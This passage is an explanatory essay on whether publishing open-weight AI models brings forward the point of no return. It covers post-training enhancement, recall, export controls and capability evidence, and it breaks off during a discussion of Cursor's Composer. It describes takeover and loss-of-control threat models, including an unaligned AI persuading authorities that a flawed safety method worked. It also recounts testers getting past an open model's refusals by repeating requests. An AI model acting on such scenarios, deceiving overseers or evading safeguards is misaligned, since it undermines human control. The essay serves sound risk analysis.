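# Whether releasing AI model weights brings the point of no return forward

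## What does the argument claim?

The developer of an open-weight AI model lets anyone download the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) this way, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own servers. Open release has given researchers and small firms access to powerful tools, but it has also caused a long dispute over safety, much of it about misuse, such as helping terrorists or hackers. By August 2026 the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

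Some writers on AI risk argue that publishing a model's weights can bring forward the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. They say this point can come as early as the day of release, even if the model passes every safety test that day, because someone may later find a way to make the same weights dangerous.

### Weights and what people do with them

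A simple spam filter might give the word "lottery" a high number and "Tuesday" a low one, add up the numbers for each email and block the messages with a high total. Those numbers are its weights. A large language model has far more of them and combines them in more complicated ways. Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion. Training sets the numbers, at great expense, and they are then stored in a file. That file and the code to run it are enough to use the model or train it further.

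Users of a closed model reach it only through a service that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse an account, block a customer who breaks its rules and filter the model's answers. Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, points out that none of these controls works once people can download the weights anonymously and run them on their own hardware. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, define open-weight models as those whose parameters, or weights, are freely available to download and adapt. Such a model need not be fully open source, since the developer can release the weights while keeping its data and training code private.

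Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. A letting agency might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its old emails to tenants, so that the model drafts replies in the agency's usual style. People also use fine-tuning to stop a model from refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safety guardrails deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can Open Weight Models Ever Be Safe*.

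Training of this sort can add a lot of ability. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve open-weight models that have had only their main training. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that these models start with an average score of 7.5%, and that human teams at the companies that made them raised it to 51.1%. Locus, an automated research system from the startup Intology, had reached 44.7% by August 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*.

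Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing its weights. A bare chatbot asked to plan a holiday will write an itinerary. The same model may be able to make the bookings if it has a browser, a calendar, a file for notes and a program that sends it back to try again when a hotel is full. Scaffolding, fine-tuning and letting a model use more computation on each answer are all post-training enhancements, a term for any method that makes an already trained model more capable.

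Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, in testing or in use. A tester who asks a model each question once, with no tools, may record a much lower score than one who has spent weeks on the instructions and scaffolding for the same model. This matters because developers and governments set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they want stronger precautions. A model can score below a threshold because it lacks the ability or because nobody has yet elicited it.

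### The critical try

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build better the next time. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that this stops working for AI at some level of capability. The essay is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Its third point concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. Yudkowsky argues that people can observe and correct alignment failures in weak systems, but that the first failure in a strong enough system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

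Yudkowsky calls the first operation of such a system the "first critical try". He gives several examples of systems that would count. One can build molecular machines and has permission to do so. Another can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. A third understands people well enough to treat them as machinery, and has some way to talk to them. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle. He expects that people could solve it in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but thinks it is difficult because they have to get it right the first time.

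A critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI system so capable that people could not survive a failure of its alignment and correct it. Whether a try is critical depends on the system's capability, not on whether a large company or a hobbyist runs it, or whether the operator knows that anything unusual is at stake.

Yudkowsky's fourth point adds a time limit. The processors that AI runs on are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. After that, weaker and weaker actors will gain the ability, using an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would delay the limit but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

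In his fifth point, he argues that a careful developer also can't solve the problem by building something too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is perfectly safe, he says, but making one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He adds in his seventh point that if someone did stop Facebook, "some eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year after that.

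In this account, the weak actors still have to build the dangerous system themselves, so they must wait until cheaper hardware and published know-how make this possible. Published weights would shorten the wait because the developer has already paid for the main training run, and everyone else would only have to enhance the model, which is much cheaper.

### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) objects to forecasters who date the arrival of world-changing AI by the growth of the world economy. He argues that they should care about the point of no return, which he defines as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". That day can come before the disaster itself, just as a driver who brakes too late on ice loses the chance to avoid a crash some seconds before the cars touch. Kokotajlo adds that the point of no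 return will probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come before the visible disaster, though the two could coincide. It might be the day a dangerous system goes into use, the day its training ends, or years earlier if less advanced AI has already set events on a bad course. Some of his scenarios involve no violence. An unaligned system would not need to defeat an army if it could neutralise the people who might oppose it, a group he describes as tiny at the time of writing. It would only have to persuade the authorities that a defective safety method had worked, by supporting the many respected people who would already be saying so. After that, its position would improve with time. In another scenario, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that society can no longer deal with the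 problem. In a third, the tools for causing a catastrophe spread and someone uses them, by accident or on purpose.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to change who would dominate the world. Yet world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it illustrates how an outcome can become very hard to change long before the most obvious sign of it appears.

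He does not list the publication of a model's weights among his candidate dates, but his definition allows it. If an irreversible act removes most of the means of preventing a later catastrophe, the point of no return is the day of that act, even if the following years are uneventful.

### Where the open-weight version comes from

Andrew Dickson stated the worry about open models at length in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. Loss of control here means, as in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts differ widely on how likely that is.

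Dickson noticed that nearly all research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to control it and will take at least basic precautions. But anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who will take no precautions. In August 2024 he visited Constellation, a research centre, and asked several leading researchers whether they considered this a major source of risk. Most worried about it much less than about the AI laboratories. They expected closed models to stay ahead, so any danger would appear first inside a company and the world would have time to act before open models caught up.

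Dickson named this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and gave four reasons for doubting it. Companies might not report what they saw. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a serious warning. Some developers would probably keep releasing model weights regardless of what the others found, and governments had not committed to stopping them. Much of his case depends on the developers who keep releasing weights. He argues that as long as the public can obtain even one powerful open model, the risk is roughly the same as if every model of that class were open.

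He also expects that someone will attempt every possible use of AI agents, however destructive. His example is ChaosGPT, which an anonymous developer created in April 2023 by giving AutoGPT, an early piece of scaffolding, the goal of destroying humanity. It did no serious damage. Dickson doesn't oppose open models in general. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, and he wrote the post partly in the hope of finding alternatives to regulation.

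His post is mainly about open models catching up with closed ones. The idea that an already published model might become dangerous later came up in the comments. One commenter proposed that developers stop publishing weights before models achieve full autonomous replication, the ability to obtain computers and money, copy themselves and keep running without human help. Someone replied that this limit was insufficient, because people can elicit the latent capabilities of open weights long after release, as cheap fine-tuning had already shown with Llama 3 405B, whereas "proliferation is immediately irreversible". They wanted to measure proliferation by a model's training compute and its skill at predicting text, not by what people can get it to do now.

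That reply restates an argument Vladimir Nesov posted on the same forum in September 2024. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, Nesov (2024) took o1 as evidence that a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could gain a great deal from extra training in reasoning. If that training needed large amounts of human labelling, few outsiders could copy it. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had become superhuman through computation alone, with no human examples. If reasoning training could work the same way, outsiders could apply it cheaply to weights that were already public. Nesov calls this unused potential in released weights an "overhang".

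A company may have to decide whether to release a model before the risk can be tested. The company and outside evaluators would test the model without the reasoning training, because the method was not yet generally available, and the model would pass. A few months later the method would be public, and the same weights, once trained with it, would cross the thresholds the evaluators had checked. Nesov did not think the open models of 2024 were capable of dangerous cognition in the form people knew at the time. Nesov's concern was that the next, larger generation would look just as harmless on the day of its release.

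### The argument in five premises

Neither Dickson nor Nesov lays the argument out step by step. Joined to Yudkowsky's critical try and Kokotajlo's point of no return, it comes to this:

1. Weights cannot be recalled. Open-weight models can spread "rapidly and permanently", as the researcher Stephen Casper puts it in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. If a developer learns a year later that a model is dangerous, it has no means of withdrawing the copies.

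2. Fixed weights grow more capable. The file stays the same, but people go on inventing post-training enhancements and can apply them to any weights they hold. What a model can do on the day of release is therefore only a lower limit on what it may do later.

3. Work before release cannot rule this out. Testers have only the methods of their own day. Safeguards that a developer trains into the model do not close the gap, because those who download it can train them away.

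4. Some developer will release anyway. Restraint by most companies does not protect anyone if a single capable one continues to publish, and among all the people who then download the weights it takes only one incautious operator to run them in a dangerous form.

5. The resulting system would be a critical try that no closed model had already posed. At some date after the release, someone enhances the weights so far that people could not survive a failure of alignment, and runs the system before any developer has run a closed model of the same capability.

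If all five hold for some release, the point of no return falls on the day of publication. Until then, the developer can prevent the critical try by keeping the file private, but afterwards nobody can prevent it or control when it happens or who makes it. The conclusion does not cover every open-weight model, and it does not require any model now in circulation to be dangerous.

In this argument, "earlier" means before the date on which a closed model would have posed the same test. This question differs from that of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A release could add a great deal of marginal risk, for instance by helping criminals, without changing the date of the critical try.

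Suppose a company publishes weights in March 2027, and methods that become public in September 2028 turn them into a system whose misalignment nobody could survive. Suppose also that, without the release, the first such system would have been a closed model in January 2030. The release then brings the critical try forward by sixteen months. It moves the point of no return to March 2027, almost three years before the closed model would have arrived. But if the closed model arrives in January 2028, its developer makes the critical try first and the release brings nothing forward.

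Which of these cases is more realistic depends partly on the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In February 2026, Dickson put the lag at six to twelve months.

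## Can released weights be taken back?

The first premise, that nobody can recall published weights, is literally true because no one can find and delete every copy. But governments and companies may still be able to make the copies harder to get and run. Whether release day is the point of no return depends on how much such measures would achieve.

### What a closed developer can still do

Suppose a company finds, a month after launch, that people are getting its model to write working malware by phrasing their requests as poems. If the model is closed, the company can search its logs for the customers who did this and ban them. It can add a filter for such requests that takes effect for everyone at once. As a last resort, it can switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the same powers.

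A closed model can be withdrawn within days and later restored. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review remarked that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology from the whole world with one secret letter. The order was legally doubtful, since it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The government later lifted the controls, according to the National Committee on US–China Relations.

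Recall works only while the developer holds all the copies. Stolen weights would be as hard to recover as published ones. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Recall also requires the developer or a government to notice the danger and be willing to lose the revenue.

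### What publication ends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that once a developer releases a model's weights, the options to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model are "lost permanently".

The safeguards that stay with the weights after release are mostly refusals that the developer trained into the model. AISI's testers easily got past them in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It sometimes refused hacking tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but when the testers repeated the request, it complied after a few attempts.

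Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. In the example of the poems, the developer of an open-weight model could upload a corrected version the same week. Most businesses would probably switch to it, but the people writing malware would keep the old one.

For many users, permanence is a reason to choose open weights. AISI counts it as a benefit that the provider cannot change or retire a model people depend on. A hospital that has spent a year testing one version on its own records can keep using that version as long as it likes, an assurance Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

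### What can still hinder the copies

A developer can attach a licence to published weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026. Willison (2026) reports that companies selling access to AI models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. A company of that size has good reason to comply because Moonshot could find it and sue it. Someone who plans to run a dangerous system in secret has very little reason to comply, and Moonshot would probably never learn that they had the weights.

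Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also take a model down. According to Bengio and colleagues, removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get the model if someone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. A site that removes a file within an hour may leave only a handful of copies, but a popular model will have spread to thousands of machines within weeks.

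Size is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. The largest open-weight models in late 2026 are Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on November 5 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Each has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to their download pages (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*; Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). That is nearly three times as many as the 1 trillion in Large 4, which Mistral released in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes even though Moonshot stores its weights in a compressed, four-bit form. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would almost fill twenty of them. Moonshot's page lists one compatible Dell server, a data-centre machine with Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

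This barrier is lower than it sounds. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, and people have learned to run models built this way on unusual hardware. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 the developer Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. By the same arithmetic, four such Macs would have room for K3, though it would run several times more slowly. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

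Most people who want to use a model as large as K3 will pay a company to run it for them. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, mostly at $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output. Like a closed developer, these hosts can see requests, filter them and close accounts. The size of the largest models therefore restores some of the control lost through publication, but gives it to companies that did not make the model.

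Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the companies that host open models and give up on export controls that do not work. But a customer banned by one host can try another. A more determined operator can rent servers from a cloud company and load the weights onto them, so that no host reads the requests. The US government once proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, but the rule never took effect.

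#### Export controls

Export controls forbid people to send certain goods or information abroad without a licence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended them to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule left out published weights because, according to Tech Policy Press, nobody can contain their worldwide distribution. The department is not currently enforcing the rule. The June order against Anthropic took effect quickly because the weights were on Anthropic's own servers, so the company only had to close the service.

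A government could instead require a licence before publication. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. It adds that such controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress and would lead users around the world to adopt Chinese models.

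Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where something has to pass through a few hands. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. US controls have limited Chinese companies' access to them since 2022, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But publishing the weights gets round this limit. The same article reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected outside companies to host K3 on their own machines once the weights were out, giving Moonshot the use of computing capacity it could not buy. Chip controls therefore do much less to restrict who can run a published model outside China than to restrict what a Chinese laboratory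 can train and serve.

The US government has also considered acting against the developers. In June 2026, a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that they had copied American models. It had instead taken narrower steps, such as banning government purchases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) states that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Listing DeepSeek might slow its work on future models,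 but it would not affect anyone who already has the weights it released.

How much these chokepoints matter depends on what an operator would need to make the published weights dangerous. If it takes thousands of advanced chips, few organisations could do it, and governments could watch most of them. If clever scaffolding and a rented server are enough, the chokepoints would stop many people but still miss a dangerous operator. They therefore help more against ordinary crime, where halving the number of offenders roughly halves the harm, than against a critical try, which needs only one operator.

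### A model with two lines

A simple model helps show what changes when weights can't be recalled. Let E(t) be the highest level of ability anyone can get from the released weights with the best methods available t years after release. Let D(t) be the lowest level of ability that the world's defences cannot contain at that time. Once E reaches D, the next person to run the fully enhanced weights makes a critical try. The scale is arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

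Suppose E is 60 and D is 90 on the day of release, a gap of 30. If E rises by 12 a year and D stays at 90, the lines cross after 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 years. If D also rises by 6 a year, the gap closes by only 6 a year and the lines cross after 5 years. If D stays at 90 and E rises by 12 a year at first but levels off at 85, because nothing more can be extracted from the weights, the lines never cross.

| Years after release | E, rising 12 a year | E, levelling off at 85 | D, fixed | D, rising 6 a year |
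|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 90 | 96 |
| 2 | 84 | 84 | 90 | 102 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 105 |
| 5 | 120 | 85 | 90 | 120 |

When both lines are straight, the time to the crossing is the gap on release day divided by the difference between the two rates:

t = (D(0) − E(0)) ÷ (yearly rise in E − yearly rise in D)

If D rises at least as fast as E, E never catches up with D. When E rises only slightly faster, a small change in either rate greatly changes when they cross. If D rises by 6 a year, slowing E from 12 to 9 a year delays the crossing from 5 years to 10.

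People can affect both lines after a release. Companies can slow E by keeping new training methods to themselves. Hosts raise D by checking their customers, and so does anyone who repairs vulnerable software. Bengio and colleagues describe many such defences, which they call societal resilience. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power companies can keep offline backups to rebuild from after a cyberattack.

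Nobody knows how fast D is rising. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that these measures work against AI, and they describe the known spending on them as small beside investment in AI itself. AISI had awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger than AISI's grants, but it also covers other causes. Progress in AI may raise both E and D, and it is uncertain which it raises more. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but an attacker could use the same kind of ability to find flaws to exploit. Defenders may also get early warning when closed models reach an ability first.

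### When release day is the point of no return

Suppose a closed model has the same numbers as in the first case. After two years, its developer sees that E has reached 84 and is still climbing, and withdraws the model, so the lines never cross. The developer of an open-weight model might see the same thing at the same time but could no longer withdraw it. To keep the lines from crossing, someone would have to slow E's growth or raise D within six months.

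Release therefore removes one option, recall. Release day is the point of no return only if the remaining options would fail.

In the first case, the point of no return depends on why D stays at 90. If no defence could raise it and nothing could slow E, the point of no return was the release itself, two and a half years before anything went wrong. But D may be fixed only because nobody has tried to raise it. Suppose a defence programme would take a year to set up and then raise D by 15 a year, which is faster than E is rising. It could prevent the crossing if it began within eighteen months of the release, so the point of no return would be the end of those eighteen months.

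The later crossing in the second case does not by itself mean a later point of no return. If defenders can never manage more than 6 a year, and nobody can slow E, the point of no return was still release day, and the outcome just takes longer to arrive. The extra time helps if people use it to find something better. Five years is long enough to change laws, replace old software or build new ways of detecting rogue systems, so a remaining option that works is more plausible than in the first case.

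In the third case there is no point of no return, since recall would never have been necessary. But a slightly higher ceiling would create one. If E levelled off at 95 instead of 85, it would cross a fixed D after two and a half years, as in the first case, even though both models would score 60 on release day.

Also, losing the ability to recall a model matters only if recall would have worked. Keeping the weights private would not have prevented the critical try if the developer had ignored the warning at 84 and left its closed model running, or if thieves had already taken the weights.

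The first premise is therefore true, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. A closed developer can watch how E and D develop and withdraw the model if they get too close to each other, but an open-weight developer has to forecast both before publishing. If the forecast is wrong, other people will have to compensate for the error.

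## How much more capable can released weights become?

The second premise is that people can keep making the same weights more capable after release. They have often done so, sometimes by a lot. But many of the most impressive figures compare the improved model with a raw base model, which is the wrong baseline for this argument.

A raw base model is what a developer has at the end of its main training run. It has learned to continue text but is bad at following instructions. If someone asks it how to make leek soup, it may reply with three more questions about soup, because web pages often list questions together. The developer then trains it to answer questions, use tools and work through problems, and releases the result as its official version. Many developers also publish the raw base model. Anyone who retrains the base model will record a big improvement, but much of that improvement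 is already in the official version.

The argument depends on released weights becoming more capable than the official version. Testers can examine the official version before release, so they know roughly what it can do, and only abilities beyond that could surprise them.

### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce answers similar to a set of good examples. The letting agency did this when it trained a model on its old emails. The computing can cost very little, and collecting good examples is often harder. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights unless a closed developer offers it as a service, in which case the developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

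Distillation is fine-tuning a model on examples written by a stronger one. Someone who wants a small model to solve physics problems can collect a few thousand worked solutions from a large model, which is far cheaper than paying physicists to write them. This requires the small model's weights but only the large model's answers, so the large model can be closed. As stronger models appear, people can therefore use them to improve weights that were released earlier.

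In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to success. Whoever runs the training needs a way to check answers, such as tests that a piece of software must pass, but doesn't have to write the answers. Reinforcement learning requires the weights, and it usually costs much more than fine-tuning on examples because the model may have to make millions of attempts.

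Scaffolding is software built around a model, and it doesn't change the weights. It takes programmers time to write and usually requires more computation per task, since it may call the model dozens of times. It needs only the model's answers, so it works with closed models as well as open ones.

People can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by asking the same question a hundred times and taking the most common reply. This needs no training, but the extra computation has to be repeated for every answer. Customers of a closed model can do much of this too, though people who hold the weights have finer control, for example over when the model stops reasoning.

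Publishing the weights matters most for fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, because these methods change the weights. People can also use scaffolding and longer reasoning on a closed model, but only as long as its developer lets them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Enhancements are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten on a reading test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) propose a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. They measure each enhancement by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it.

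Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and an enhancement raises this to 50%. If an ordinary model would need compute C′ to score 50%, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

One case that Davidson and colleagues studied is Toolformer, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 21 times as many, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore record the gain as more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer barely improved at translation,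 so the gain there was about 1.

Their other estimates include these:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from failed attempts | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
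| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 1% of that is about $500,000, which far more people could afford.

The unit can't measure every enhancement, because some scaffolds let a model do things it can't do at all without them. In 2023, for example, a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots synthesised several chemicals. The unit can also overstate how much an enhancement helps. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following tests, but none on many other language tests.

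These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have also adopted many of the methods. An advanced model released in 2026 usually reasons step by step and uses tools, so adding these later would not bring the same improvement. The paper also did not establish how enhancements combine. Two enhancements with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 25 if they worked independently, but less if both corrected the same weakness.

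### A thousand worked examples

OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, the reasoning model behind Nesov's argument. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and used a Google Gemini model to write out the reasoning for each. They kept 1,000 examples that were hard, varied and well formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an official Alibaba model from 2024 with 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

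The researchers tested the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for schools. Alibaba's version had solved eight (26.7%), and the retrained model solved fifteen. They then lengthened the model's reasoning. Whenever it was about to stop, they blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". This often led the model to recheck its work, and it solved two more problems, for a score of 56.7%. On a set of PhD-level science questions, retraining and longer reasoning together raised the score from 49.0% to 59.6%.

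Thirty problems is a small test, but the retrained model beat Alibaba's official version, and at a trivial cost. A tester could easily have missed this gain. When the researchers asked Alibaba's version each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still could not match the retrained model.

A thousand examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, especially since only 53.6% of their answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already acquired the ability to reason during its main training on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning only activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the result more confidently, as revealing an ability "latent in pretrained weights".

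The researchers soon improved on their own result with a new version, s1.1. They trained the same student model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a newly released open-weight model that was a better teacher than Gemini.

The comment on Dickson's post that cited Llama 3 405B relied on this experiment to claim that the same 1,000 examples could cheaply turn that model into a reasoning model. But the s1 experiment did not test this. Muennighoff and colleagues retrained Qwen, and s1.1 also used Qwen models, in several sizes, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

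The claim about Llama is therefore a plausible extrapolation to a model with more than twelve times as many parameters. If fine-tuning time grows in proportion to parameters, it would take about ninety chip-hours, which is still little compute, and Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. But if the ability comes from the main training, the result depends on what Meta put into that training, which cannot be inferred from the success with Qwen.

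### Agents that retrain models

The s1 experiment needed a team of skilled researchers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do such work alone. Each agent received a base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. The base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which range from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The agent had to make its model as good as possible at one of seven tests, which covered school arithmetic, competition maths, graduate science, coding, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. It could use any data and any method, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another AI model checked for cheating.

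In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Before training, Gemma scored zero on a first check. Claude found a public dataset and started training on 203,178 examples, but that attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the examples to 20,000, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. The final score was 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes. Claude's usage cost $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost up to $30.

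The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, less than half the official versions' 51.1%.

The untrained models scored 18.1% when the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt, so about two-thirds of the gain behind the best agent's tripling was available without any training. Rank and colleagues explain that untrained models can often produce the right answer but give it in the wrong format. The results on individual tests fit this explanation. Opus 4.6 raised the score for using software tools, which depends almost entirely on format, from 1.5% to 75.9%. But on graduate science questions, the models most agents trained still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

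In three cases, an agent beat the official version. One agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of software tool use, against 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official model. On graduate science, an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31% for Google's version. The agents had an easier task than the developers because they could train for a single test, while Google needed a general assistant. But a criminal or a reckless experimenter may also care about only one ability.

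Later scores are higher. The ICML (a machine-learning conference) version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Clark reports that Intology's Locus scored 44.7% using Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus. The 23.2% and 44.7% scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress from March to August. The two Opus 5 scores are more informative because they show how much the same model improved with better scaffolding.

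Intology also built a variant of the benchmark without the limit of ten hours on one chip. On that variant, Locus scored 51.6% using more than 4,000 H100-hours, which would cost at least $10,000 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues quote. The models Locus trained collectively beat the official Qwen3-1.7B across the whole set of tests, although it took several retrained models to beat a single general one.

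People who want to retrain open weights can use an open-weight model to do it. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3, whose weights are public, scored 36.6% on PostTrainBench, compared with 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for Claude Fable 5. Someone who has downloaded K3 can use it to retrain other published weights without any company seeing what it is doing.

### Companies that build on released weights

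The models in PostTrainBench are tiny by the standards of 2026. Better evidence about large models comes from companies that retrain them for sale. Cursor makes a programming tool in which AI agents write and edit code. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's 1-trillion-parameter model. Cursor first continued the main training with a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely copied the software its customers use.

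Two months later, in May 2026, the company trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this version was trained with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises generated by software. In one kind of exercise, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether the model succeeded.

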